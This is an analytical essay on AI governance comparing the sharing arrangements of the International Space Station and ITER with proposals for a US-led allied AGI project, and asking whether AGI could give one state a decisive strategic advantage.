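# Why AGI may be harder to share among contributing states than the International Space Station or ITER

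## How the space station and ITER share, and what an AGI project would share

The International Space Station (ISS) is a laboratory in low Earth orbit that the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries built and run together. ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France with which seven members, including China, Russia and the United States, hope to show that nuclear fusion can work as an energy source. Both use contribution-based sharing, in which a state provides money, parts or expertise and gets access, results or votes in return. Some researchers have proposed developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a similar way, through a project that the United States would lead and its allies would join. AGI here means AI that performs about as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks, following Forethought's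 *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

The obvious worry about these proposals is that states could share a space laboratory and a fusion experiment because neither added much to anyone's military power, whereas AGI might add a great deal. How far this worry holds depends partly on what states agreed to share in the two older projects. They agreed to share less than the word "partnership" suggests, and the two agreements differ considerably.

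### The space station

The ISS began as an American project in January 1984, when the US president directed NASA to put a station into orbit and invited friends and allies of the United States to take part. Canada, Japan and member states of the European Space Agency (ESA) accepted, and Russia joined after an invitation in December 1993. The treaty that governs the station, the Intergovernmental Agreement of January 1998, has five parties because the European governments act as one. Its text is a schedule to Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999).

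Under the treaty, a party earns the right to use the station by supplying part of it. A party that supplies a "user element", usually a laboratory, keeps the use of it, minus any share it owes to others. A party that supplies infrastructure, such as Canada's robotic arm, receives a fixed share of the use of other parties' laboratories. Memoranda between NASA and each of the other space agencies set the percentages.

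According to ESA's *International Space Station legal framework*, Europe gets 8.3 percent of the station's shared resources, such as communications, and 8.3 percent of crew time, or about 13 hours a week. It has the use of 51 percent of its own laboratory, Columbus, and bartered the rest to NASA for transport on the space shuttle. Parties may also barter or sell hours they do not need. Very little money passes between the parties. Each pays for its own hardware and covers a share of the common running costs, often by doing some of the work itself.

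The United States leads the management and coordination of the space station. The joint management bodies aim for consensus, and the memoranda set out procedures for when they can't reach it, but NASA is responsible for overall engineering, safety requirements and planning. The other parties keep ownership of their modules and manage them, and each has a right to send crew.

The space station's rules limit the sharing of know-how. A party must give another party the technical data it needs to do its job on the station, unless doing so would break the supplying party's national laws. The supplying party can restrict data to station use by marking them as export-controlled, and the two parties exchange classified data only if both agree. A Japanese researcher can therefore work in an American module without learning how American engineers designed it.

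Two other clauses in the treaty matter for the comparison with AGI. The treaty covers only the hardware on an agreed list, so no party has a claim on capabilities that another party adds later. Any state can leave on a year's notice, but because the treaty describes Canada's contribution as essential, Canada must, if it leaves, make sure that the United States can keep using the Canadian hardware. Canada must supply drawings, software, spares and tooling, and the United States must compensate it for what it transfers.

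### ITER

ITER has no comparable leader. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. According to ITER, Europe, as host, bears 45.6 percent of the construction cost and the other six bear 9.1 percent each. Members provide nine-tenths of this as finished components, systems or buildings. This arrangement is expensive because seven sets of suppliers have to make parts that fit together, but it gives every member's industry some practice in fusion before anyone attempts a prototype power plant.

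In return, each ITER member gets all of the scientific results and intellectual property that the project generates. South Korea, which contributes 9.1 percent, is entitled to the same results as Europe, which contributes 45.6 percent. On the ISS, a contribution entitles a partner to only a set share of the station's resources, because an hour of an astronaut's time can go to only one user, while all seven ITER members can use the same plasma measurement.

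"All results" is narrower than it sounds, however. The ITER Agreement, whose text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), grades access by purpose:

- For publicly sponsored fusion research, members license to one another, free of royalties, whatever they generate in the project.
- For commercial fusion, they must offer a licence, but they may charge for it, on terms no worse than they give to third parties.
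- For uses outside fusion, they have only an encouragement to strike commercial deals.
- For trade secrets that a supplier already held and built into a component, a member owes other members' research programmes only its "best efforts" to license the secret or sell the part.

Members' votes on the ITER Council reflect their contributions, but the largest decisions must be unanimous, including those on the total budget, changes in cost sharing, the choice of director-general and the admission of new members. Iotti, in *ITER--Is it a model For International Scientific Cooperation?*, wrote as chair of the council that any member's domestic agency could in effect block a decision of the director-general, and he called the result "a loose collaboration of competing interests". He blamed much of the trouble on an unfinished design and a weak cost estimate at the start, and did not conclude that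 the model was wrong. Still, a government in a hurry would probably not accept an arrangement that gives each of seven members a near-veto.

Leaving ITER is harder than leaving the ISS. No member may give notice of withdrawal in the first ten years, the host may not withdraw at all, and a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. The benefits of ITER depend on membership. When the United Kingdom left Euratom, the European atomic energy body through which it took part, the project kept honouring its contracts with British firms but stopped signing new ones. Members can still exclude outsiders from knowledge that everyone could use at once.

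### What an AGI project could hand out

The fullest proposal inspired by these science projects comes from Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI" and lists CERN, the ISS and ITER as inspirations. The idea is often called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. European states pooled their money to create CERN because particle accelerators had outgrown the budgets of single universities and then of small countries. Belfield expects the computing clusters that train the largest AI models to go the same way, with cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030.

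In Belfield's plan, the United States is the lead state, which hosts and controls most of the joint project. The partners, states that contribute without controlling it, are Canada, Australia and liberal democracies in Europe and East Asia. They would bring money and things the United States lacks or has too little of. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and Taiwan has TSMC, which makes the chips. Britain and Canada have researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap, plentiful electricity. AI companies would also join, since Belfield thinks nationalisation is too costly and unpopular to be likely. The project would start with a pilot, grow by one generation of chips at a time if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb most of the largest training runs.

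*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, sets out a rival plan in more contractual detail. It is modelled on Intelsat, the body through which the United States and its allies built a satellite network in the 1960s. The plan should be read as a sketch, since Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the work as unfinished and as a line of research the organisation does not plan to continue. Together, the two plans give a fair idea of what there is to distribute.

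| | Belfield | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Users in all participating countries could send requests to a model that the project runs centrally | Cheap but restricted access, even for non-members, if they stop training frontier models |
| Model weights | Possible transfer to licensed bodies in each country, under monitoring | Encrypted parts held by each founding member; two-thirds of them must agree to unlock the whole |
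| Computing power | Cluster in the United States; used chips sold or passed on to partners | Data centres spread over the founding members, half of them in the United States, with kill switches open to every founder's leadership |
| Revenue | Companies profit; no formula for states, though the United States gains most | Returns on equity: 52 percent for the United States, 15 for other founders, 10 for countries in good standing, 23 for sale |
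| Votes | Probably none for allies, who would be consulted | In line with equity; major decisions need two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |

An AGI project could give its partners access to its model or a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model and retrain it for purposes its makers never approved. A partner with access alone sends requests to a machine controlled by someone else, who can cut off the service. Access is thus close to what Europe has on the ISS, hours on equipment that others help to run, while a transfer of weights is closer to the free licence that ITER's members have. Belfield compares such a transfer to an enrichment plant shipping low-enriched uranium to power stations under inspection. In his version, inspectors would check that nobody copied the model or trained dangerous abilities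 into it.

Forethought's scheme would split the model's encrypted weights among the founders, but none could run the model from its own part. The split therefore gives partners a veto, not a working system. Similarly, the voting rules let the United States, with 52 percent of the vote, settle ordinary questions alone and block any proposal, but it needs allies to change the model's basic goals, release its weights or deploy it.

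Belfield considers several voting systems, from consensus to the weighted votes of the World Bank, and expects Washington to accept none of them, because each risks gridlock or a decision the US opposes. The allies would still be able to object and to withdraw. They would also negotiate terms before joining, and the ISS treaty suggests they would need to watch for a term that gave them a right to the current model but no claim on later additions. That right would lose most of its value as soon as the lead state trained the next model.

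### The objection

Belfield sees a "serious disanalogy" between frontier AI and his three inspirations, CERN, ITER and the ISS. Those projects are primarily scientific, he writes, and lack "significant dual-use implications" (dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications). Frontier AI has such implications and is arguably a vital strategic asset. He therefore rules out a joint project with China and prefers the precedent of the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies. A country's payments to that programme helped determine how much technology it received and how early.

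It is easy to take this concession for more than it is. Belfield's point is that *adversaries* will not build AGI together. He still thinks that allies can, and when he ranks his project against a private one and a purely national one he puts it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and two other counts, though last on feasibility. The objection that the rest of the argument turns on goes further and applies to allies too. It has four premises:

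1. The outputs of the ISS and ITER are non-rival, meaning that one party can use them without leaving less for others.
2. Those outputs are militarily marginal, so a state loses little security when others have them as well.
3. AGI may confer a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others if it chooses.
4. A state that faces stakes of this size will not honour a deal to share.

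The conclusion is that contribution-based sharing would fail for AGI even though it worked for the two science projects.

The first premise gives the argument little support by itself. The ISS parties share crew time even though it is rival, and model weights are about as non-rival as a good can be, since a copy takes nothing from the original. AGI would differ in its positional value, which is the value a holder loses when others get the same thing. A fusion measurement is worth as much to Japan after India has read it, while a military lead disappears once everyone has the same capability. So the contrast depends on military significance, and if the station or the reactor had more of that than the second premise allows, their record would count in favour of sharing AGI.

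The fourth premise conflates two ways a deal can fail. A lead state may refuse to sign because it cares about relative gains (what it gets compared with what others get) and would rather have a smaller benefit alone than a larger one that also helps its partners. Or it may sign in good faith and break its word later. This is a commitment problem, in which the deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break it. Partners who foresee this may decline to contribute at all. Generous terms might overcome a partner's doubts about its share, but they would not stop a leader that no longer needed the treaty from breaking it.

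There are three replies, each giving the lead state a reason to keep sharing. The first is that the lead state is itself safer when its partners are better protected, an effect called a security spillover. The second is that both partners and people inside the lead state have grounds to insist on joint control, because they fear unilateral misuse, in which one state, or a faction that controls it, turns AGI against other states or its own citizens. The third is input dependence. As long as the lead state needs chips, machines, talent or energy that its partners control, it cannot cut them off without damaging its own project.

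## What the space station and ITER produce, and why it could be shared

According to the objection's first two premises, the ISS and ITER produce scientific knowledge that everyone can use at once and that has little bearing on war. The partners also get working time in orbit, practice for their industries, and prestige. They share each of these on different terms, and comparing the terms helps show what makes a thing easy or hard to share.

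| Output | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Does it lose value when others have it too? | How the partners handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific results | No | Rarely, outside a race for a patent | ITER members all receive them; ISS users can keep their data confidential |
| Crew time and laboratory space | Yes | Hardly | Fixed shares, which partners can barter or sell |
| Industrial know-how | No, but it is slow to pass on | Yes, for competing firms | Each ITER member builds parts at home |
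| Prestige | Partly | Yes | National modules and crew members on the ISS; senior posts at ITER |
| AGI model weights | No | Possibly a great deal | Undecided |
| Computing power to run an AGI | Yes | Depends on the use | Undecided |

The ISS partners trade crew time without much trouble because hours are easy to count, divide and swap, even though an hour used by one partner is unavailable to the others. In one memorandum, NASA and ESA agreed that Europe would supply equipment in return for early use of the station.

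ITER's members build parts at home partly to gain know-how. According to ITER, each member has a domestic agency that contracts directly with that member's companies. An Indian engineer can learn to weld a section of the reactor vessel without a Korean engineer losing the skill. But much of this skill stays with the people who did the job and can't be passed on through drawings, so ITER shares know-how mainly by giving every member some of the work.

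Prestige is the hardest of the four to share, because some of it comes from having what others lack. Only one country could host ITER, and France and Japan competed to do so until 2005. France won, and in compensation Japan got the right to nominate the first director-general, more staff posts than its payments would have earned, and related research facilities in Japan. On the ISS, each partner registers its own modules, keeps legal jurisdiction over them and has a right to send crew "on an equitable basis".

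If the obstacle to sharing were rivalry, meaning that one state's use leaves less for the others, AGI would be easier to share than the space station, because each state could have its own copy of the model weights. Running a copy takes chips, which are rival, but states can divide computing time as easily as crew time.

Non-rivalry may even make AGI harder to share. An hour of crew time is gone once a partner has used it, but a partner that receives an AGI's weights keeps them, and so does anyone who steals them. Each partner that holds a copy also gives thieves another target. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels set out by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service is harder still.

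### Positional value

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch distinguished ordinary material goods from "positional" ones, which are scarce in some absolute or social sense, or which get worse as more people use them. Education was one of his examples. A degree helps someone get a job partly because other applicants don't have one. If they all get degrees, the first graduate knows as much as before but no longer has an advantage over them. So something can be non-rival and still lose much of its value when others acquire it.

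A little notation helps to keep the two properties apart. Suppose a state has something useful and is deciding whether to let a partner have it too. Let *r* be the value of the use that the state gives up by sharing, *e* the value of the edge it loses because the partner no longer lacks the thing, and *c* the value of what the partner contributes in return. Leaving aside any other effects, sharing pays when

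*c* > *r* + *e*.

To call something non-rival is to say that *r* is close to zero. The size of *e* is a separate matter.

If ESA gives Japan one of its roughly 13 weekly hours of crew time on the space station, it loses an hour of its own experiments, so *r* is whatever that hour was worth. But *e* is close to zero, because the 12 hours ESA keeps are as useful as before, whatever Japan does with its hour. ESA should therefore accept any trade that brings it more benefit than the hour it gives up. The calculation changes if a European company is racing a Japanese one to patent a drug. The treaty allows for such competition by letting partners take measures to keep users' data confidential when it passes through the station's communication systems.

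For ITER, suppose a Japanese firm finds a cheap way to make the superconducting coils that hold the hot fuel in place. Japan would have just as many coils after telling the other members the method, so *r* is zero. But if fusion becomes an industry, the firm would lose the sales it would have made as the only cheap supplier, so *e* could be large. ITER's licensing rules reflect this by letting members charge for commercial use.

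In both projects, the partners share generously where *e* is small and become more guarded as it grows. This suggests, but only weakly, that positional value matters more than rivalry, since lawyers would protect trade secrets in almost any joint venture. With AGI weights, *r* is tiny, but *e* could exceed anything a partner could offer if the edge is military. The second premise, that the science projects' outputs mattered little for war, still has to be examined.

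### The Pentagon and the space station

Not all the ISS partners assumed the station was militarily unimportant. In 1986 and 1987 they quarrelled over its military use so badly that the partnership nearly collapsed.

The Pentagon had opposed the station in 1984, fearing that it would take money from the space shuttle, and had told NASA that the military didn't need it. NASA presented the station to prospective partners as a civil project but never promised to keep the military out. Its administrator wrote in March 1984 that the station would be open to any paying customer, including the Defense Department, for peaceful purposes. For two years the partners heard mostly that the station was civil, and little about its possible military use.

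In December 1986 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, made it known that the Pentagon wanted to keep open the option of research on the station. The main reason seems to have been the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles, some of them in space. A defence official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Use Space Station for ‘Star Wars’* said the station would operate for 30 years or more, and asked whether defence and intelligence might find a use for it in that time. The article also cited a trade magazine's report that the United States would postpone the next round of talks until it had a position that denied Europe, Japan and Canada a veto over the Pentagon.

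The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 257* (3 February 1987) gave the American negotiators new guidance. The drafts that the United States sent its partners in January and February would have let it use its share of the station for national security. It could also have blocked a partner's use of that partner's own laboratory if American security or foreign policy were at stake, while the partner would have had no matching right. In public the tone was gentler. A source told the Los Angeles Times (*Platform Will Be Used Peacefully, U.S. Promises Its Partners in Space*) that the station would serve only peaceful purposes, but that the United States wanted to preserve its research options on its own parts of the station.

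By April, Weinberger had written to the secretary of state that the United States must be prepared to "go forward alone if the price of cooperation is too high", the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported. By "price" he meant a ban on American military activity, or an equal say for the others in running the station. Europe then planned to spend $2 billion on its module, Japan $1 billion and Canada $800 million. In the notation above, Weinberger was saying that *c* was too small.

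None of the partners demanded a ban on all military work. Japan indicated that it might accept small military research projects, and ESA took a similar view. ESA wanted the partners to decide by consensus, case by case, whether a proposed use was peaceful, but the Pentagon would not let a group of up to 14 countries review its activities. The dispute was over who would decide, and a joint AGI project would face the same question about military uses of its model.

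The Pentagon made some concessions in late April, when it looked as if Reagan would side with NASA, and negotiators spent the next year and a half settling the details. The United States signed the agreements with Japan, Canada and nine European countries on 29 September 1988, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., 11 Nations Sign Pact for Space Station*. The 1998 treaty, as published by the Government of Canada, keeps the compromise. Article 1 commits the partners to "peaceful purposes, in accordance with international law", but the treaty does not define the phrase. Under Article 9, the partner that provides a module decides whether a proposed use of that module is peaceful, but it cannot use this power to deny other partners resources from shared infrastructure, such as electricity.

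This left Canada in a weaker position than Europe or Japan. Its robotic arm counted as infrastructure, so Canada could not stop the Pentagon from using it. Canada instead secured the right to have the United States buy it out if the two countries had a dispute they could not resolve, which led to the special terms for Canadian withdrawal. In letters exchanged at the signing in 1988, the partners also acknowledged that the United States could use its own modules and the infrastructure for national security, within the limits of peaceful purposes and international law. Moving this acknowledgement from the main agreement to letters made it less visible to voters in Europe and Japan but changed little of substance.

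The station probably did not have great military value. When Congress demanded a list of possible uses, the Pentagon's report of March 1988 gave 13 experiments as examples. Eight were nearly identical to experiments the Pentagon already had approval to fly on the shuttle. The report included no weapons tests, although it allowed for research related to missile defence.

There were good technical reasons for this modesty. The station would follow a low, predictable path and carry foreign astronauts, and a study for the Air Force put the cost of adequate security at about $1 billion. The station would also make a poor depot for servicing spy satellites, many of which orbit over the poles. The physicist Richard Garwin calculated that delivering one ton to such a satellite would take a launch weight of about 20 tons directly from the ground, but about 1,200 tons by way of the station.

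The space station passes over most of the inhabited world, in an orbit that reaches 51.6 degrees north and south. The partners chose this orbit so that Russian rockets could get to the station easily. The orbit that NASA planned in the 1980s would have kept it within 28.5 degrees of the equator, where its crew could not have seen any of the Soviet Union. One common argument that the station is useless for surveillance relies on that earlier plan and no longer holds. Still, an unmanned satellite can watch the ground for longer and change its path, and its work is easier to keep secret.

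The second premise is therefore roughly right about the ISS, partly because the partners left judgements about military use to each module's owner and kept sensitive technology out of the common pool. Rockets are the most obvious example, since a country that can put a laboratory into orbit knows much of what it needs to build a long-range missile. Under Article 12, partners reach the station on their own launchers or obtain launches from each other as a service, so they don't have to teach each other to build rockets. This was also true of Russia, which was invited partly because of fears about where its engineers might otherwise sell their skills.

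The treaty's limits on technical data follow the same approach. They don't normally apply to data that partners need to connect their modules and run them safely. They still bind a partner that withdraws. The treaty also covers inventions made aboard that have military uses. Article 21 prevents a state from using its secrecy laws to stop a foreign inventor from seeking a patent in another partner state, but only if that other state can also keep sensitive patent applications secret.

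### Keeping China out

The value of a technological lead depends on which country would catch up. The United States gave Japan and Russia rights on the space station, but it has never been willing to do the same for China. In April 2011 Congress passed a spending act that included the Wolf Amendment, a clause by Republican Representative Frank Wolf. It barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies without specific authorisation from Congress, and from hosting official Chinese visitors at its facilities. Congress has renewed the restriction in later spending acts, with later versions permitting exceptions if NASA certifies, among other things, that the contact poses no risk of transferring technology that matters to national or economic security.

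China was already excluded from the ISS when the amendment passed, though people often cite the amendment as the reason. China had never been a party to the treaty, and Article 9 requires consensus among all the partners before an outsider can use any of the laboratories, so every partner already had a veto. The amendment is also written for bilateral dealings, while the station is a multilateral project. But the amendment did make China's exclusion much harder to reverse. China went on to build its own station, Tiangong, where crews have lived since 2021.

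Security was only one motive. Wolf persistently criticized the Chinese government's human rights record, and his supporters worried about commercial espionage as well as missiles. The episode shows that contribution-based sharing can break down even over a laboratory with modest military value if the potential partner is a rival. Yet China and the United States are both full members of ITER, entitled to all its results. The Wolf Amendment does not cover the Energy Department, which runs the American part of ITER. The difference may be due to Wolf's committee assignment, but it is also consistent with the idea that sharing magnetic fusion gives away less than sharing spaceflight does.

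### Two branches of fusion

Fusion research offers a better test, because one of its two main branches is much closer to nuclear weapons than the other. In both, scientists try to fuse light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen, to release energy. *Magnetic confinement*, the method used at ITER, holds a thin, very hot gas of charged particles with magnetic fields. *Inertial confinement* crushes a tiny capsule of fuel, usually with lasers, so quickly that the fuel burns before it can fly apart. In one version, the lasers heat the walls of a small cavity, and X-rays from the walls compress the capsule inside. A hydrogen bomb also uses radiation to compress fusion fuel, but the radiation comes from an atomic explosion.

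The American government treated the two branches very differently. It began its magnetic programme, Project Sherwood, in secret in the early 1950s. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present*, officials acknowledged the project and its sites in 1955 and released much of the basic theory in 1957. In 1958 they cleared one experimental device for exhibition at a United Nations conference in Geneva, then declassified the whole project except for devices with a weapons application. In 1959 they declassified "all information on controlled fusion".

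Britain and the Soviet Union also presented their magnetic research at Geneva, and scientists from the rival blocs were soon comparing results. In 1969 a British team took its own equipment to Moscow and confirmed that a Soviet design, the tokamak, was reaching much higher temperatures than Western machines. ITER is a very large tokamak. Its members have promised to use what they get from the project only for peaceful purposes, but they have not argued over what that means at anything like the length the space station's partners did.

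Inertial fusion research took decades longer to declassify than magnetic fusion research. In 1964 the American government classified laser research above 100 gigawatts of power or one kilojoule per pulse. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran American nuclear research, covered both branches in its *WNP 35 Classification Bulletin Lasers and Thermonuclear Burn* (1970). Work on confining hot gas with electromagnetic fields alone was unclassified, while calculations or experiments aimed at a pure fusion explosion were secret. According to the Department of Energy, in 1972 officials released the basic idea of using a laser to compress a simple pellet. They did not acknowledge until 1979 that some designs trapped radiation to compress a separate piece of fuel, and did not release approved sketches of such designs, without dimensions, until 1990.

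The main change came after 7 December 1993, which the National Academies give as the date of energy secretary Hazel O'Leary's Openness Initiative. According to Physics Today's *Veil of secrecy is lifted from parts of Livermore's laser fusion program* (1994), researchers in Japan, Germany and elsewhere had until then seen only general accounts of important work at Nova, the most powerful fusion laser of the time. The new rules declassified most information about laboratory capsules that were up to a centimetre across and absorbed no more than 10 megajoules. Information about capsules that contained bomb material or imitated a particular weapon stayed secret.

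This is fairly good evidence that military significance affects what a government will share. Magnetic and inertial fusion use the same fuel and have the same civilian goal, and for decades the same government made the rules for both. The pattern also holds within each branch. Officials held back weapons-related devices when they opened magnetic fusion, and they first released the parts of inertial fusion that revealed the least about bombs.

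There are other explanations for at least some of the difference, though:

- **Magnetic fusion was far from working.** By 1958 researchers had found that hot gas escaped from their magnetic fields much faster than they had hoped. A government gives up little by sharing a technology that nobody can yet use. Officials in the early 1950s had in fact seen military value in it, because a working reactor would produce neutrons that could make plutonium. That prospect had receded, so the technology's remoteness may have mattered more than its nature.
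- **The branches had different sponsors.** Weapons laboratories wanted large lasers for their own work, so inertial fusion could draw on military budgets. Magnetic fusion had no such patron, and its machines became too expensive for most countries to build alone. Its researchers therefore had a stronger reason to look for partners.
- **Other countries were catching up.** The announcement of the 1993 decision noted that foreign scientists were already publishing their own results, as Physics Today reported. The Cold War had also ended. Secrecy is worth less once rivals have worked out the secret, whatever its military value.

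I would put a good deal of weight on the first of these, since it bears directly on AGI.

States shared magnetic fusion research while any payoff was decades away, and they might have been less willing to if a reactor had been about to work. Governments might likewise find it easier to agree to share AGI while it still looks distant.

The long secrecy around inertial fusion is better evidence about sharing with the world than about sharing within an alliance, which limits what the comparison shows about the AGI proposals. Declassifying a design releases it to everyone, including enemies, but a government that won't do that may still show the design to a close ally under strict conditions.

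In both branches of fusion research and on the space station, officials could separate the sensitive part from the rest. On the ISS they could define that part by module or set of drawings, and in inertial fusion by a capsule's size and the energy it absorbed. It is harder to see how they would divide a general-purpose AI model, because the same weights might help one user design a drug and another plan a cyberattack. A project could filter partners' requests, but only if the partners had no copy of the weights.

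Regulators looking for a measurable limit have mostly settled on the amount of computing power used to train a model. Belfield describes this as a proxy, which governments use because they often learn what a system can do only after training. The members of an AGI project would probably have to agree on who gets the model before they knew how dangerous it was.

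## Whether AGI could give one state a decisive advantage

The more power the members of an AGI project expected the model to give its holder, the harder they would bargain over access. In the extreme case, the holder would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same definition to national economies.

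The definition concerns what a state could do, regardless of its intentions, and it is hard to meet. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that dominating others may take much more than the power to destroy them. Russia could destroy most large American cities, but this doesn't let it rule the United States, which could do the same to Russia.

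Partners in a shared AGI project could have reason to worry even if nobody could use AGI to dominate the whole world. An American lead that left Russia's and China's missiles in working order might still let Washington dictate terms to Canada or Japan, which have no nuclear weapons.

People who think AGI could give one state a decisive advantage usually expect it to come from cyber operations, faster weapons development, faster economic growth than other states, or AI that speeds up AI research. All four start from a lead in AI, and it is easy to misjudge how much advantage such a lead gives.

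### The size of a lead

Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every four months, and two states improve at the same pace, with one of them *L* months behind. The leader's score is then 2^(*L*/4) times the follower's. A 4-month lead is a factor of 2 and a 12-month lead is a factor of 8. If progress sped up so that the measure doubled every two months, the same leads would be worth much more:

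| Lead | Ratio if capability doubles every 4 months | Ratio if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 4 |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 |
| 24 months | 64 | 4,096 |

One measure people use to compare AI models is the "time horizon" from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in about half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. An eightfold lead might mean that one state's model can manage tasks that take a person a full working day, while the other's can manage tasks that take an hour.

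An eightfold ratio would not mean that the first state was eight times as powerful, partly because the size of the ratio depends on the choice of scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use another common measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. For mathematical convenience, they define capability as the exponential of the score, which turns the 16 points into a factor of almost nine million. Over roughly the same stretch of progress, engineers at Anthropic estimated that using Claude had made them four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely too high.

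A state also has to turn AI capability into something that matters to other states. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes this its main argument about the United States and China. An AGI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. In some cases, a state might not be able to convert the capability at all. CNAS also lists large-scale loss of control over AI among the ways AGI could change the balance of power. The leading state might well be the most exposed to that risk.

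An AI lead can still produce a military lead when this conversion is slow. If a new weapon takes three years to design, test and build once a state's AI is good enough to help, a state with a 12-month lead in AI would be the only one with the weapon for a year. Its rivals would have equally good AI two years before the weapon was ready, but they would then need three years as well. The delay would give rivals warning, however, and they could hide their forces, build more of them, steal the design or threaten war.

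### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months would matter more if it grew. It might grow if the leader's AI did much of the research for its successor, and that successor did even more of the research for the next one.

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out whether this is happening. In their model, more capable AI adds to research effort, research makes training algorithms more efficient, and better algorithms make AI more capable. They measure each link as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one percent. Progress speeds up by itself, with no growth in the number of researchers or chips, if

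(return to research) × (research effort gained from AI capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

They put the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They put the third at about 6.5, based on the historical relation between computing power and scores on the Epoch index. The second term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

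Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which comes to about 9 percent per point when spread over 16 points. On these figures, the loop has a little under three-fifths of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself. But they think the loop seems to be getting stronger, and they can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

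This calculation is rough, and changing one input can reverse its result. One of the published estimates they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that figure alone lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent already observed. Other errors would have the opposite effect. The engineers were guessing at their own productivity, and speeding up an engineer's tasks doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Research effort may also be growing much faster than it did, in which case each unit of effort produces less progress than the model assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

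Other evidence suggests that AI is becoming useful in research. In a comparison that Anthropic published, its Mythos Preview model made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Outside forecasters were more cautious in August 2025 about a tripling in the growth rate of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. These forecasts don't directly contradict Clark's, because they concern a different event and were made nine months earlier.

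The main reason for doubt is that research takes more than ideas. By one estimate, about 90 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. An AI that produced ten times as many ideas would still need chips to test them, and data centres to house the chips. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A shortage of good data or a lack of what researchers call "taste" (the sense of which problems are worth working on) could also slow the loop.

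Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether AI self-improvement has begun to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the process with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. In this model, a developer can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be fast while the number is still below 1. A government tracking a rival's AI releases might not notice the change until the rival was far ahead.

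To gain a decisive advantage this way, a state would have to keep the loop largely to itself. If a follower's loop starts four months later and runs the same course, the leader may become many times more capable than the follower, but it has only four months to use each gain before the follower matches it. The leader would have to protect its weights and methods from theft, which AI companies were not well placed to do when Belfield reviewed their security in 2024. Its AI would also have to be good at more than AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in fields where a computer can check its own answers, such as software and mathematics, and only later in messier fields.

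### Cyber operations

AI may progress quickly at hacking, because an attacker's AI can often find out at once whether an attempt has succeeded. Software can also be deployed without building factories. If AGI gave a state a sudden military advantage, the advantage might appear first in hacking.

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers the possibility that a still more capable AI could provide a "wonder weapon" that breaks through an enemy's cyber defences and disables its command systems. For such a weapon to be decisive, the attacker would have to do several difficult things: find flaws in the systems that matter most, get access to them, and disable them all at about the same time. The victim's forces would then have to stay disabled until the attacker had disarmed them or forced a surrender. A cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity for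 a week, for example, would do serious harm but leave its submarines armed with missiles.

Gaining access to a rival's systems may be the hardest part of a cyberattack. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* notes that infrastructure becomes vulnerable to new kinds of cyberattack once its operators connect it to a network. Armed forces can keep some systems off networks, or fall back on people and paper. An attacker also can't fully rehearse against the real target without risking discovery, so it wouldn't know in advance whether the plan would work.

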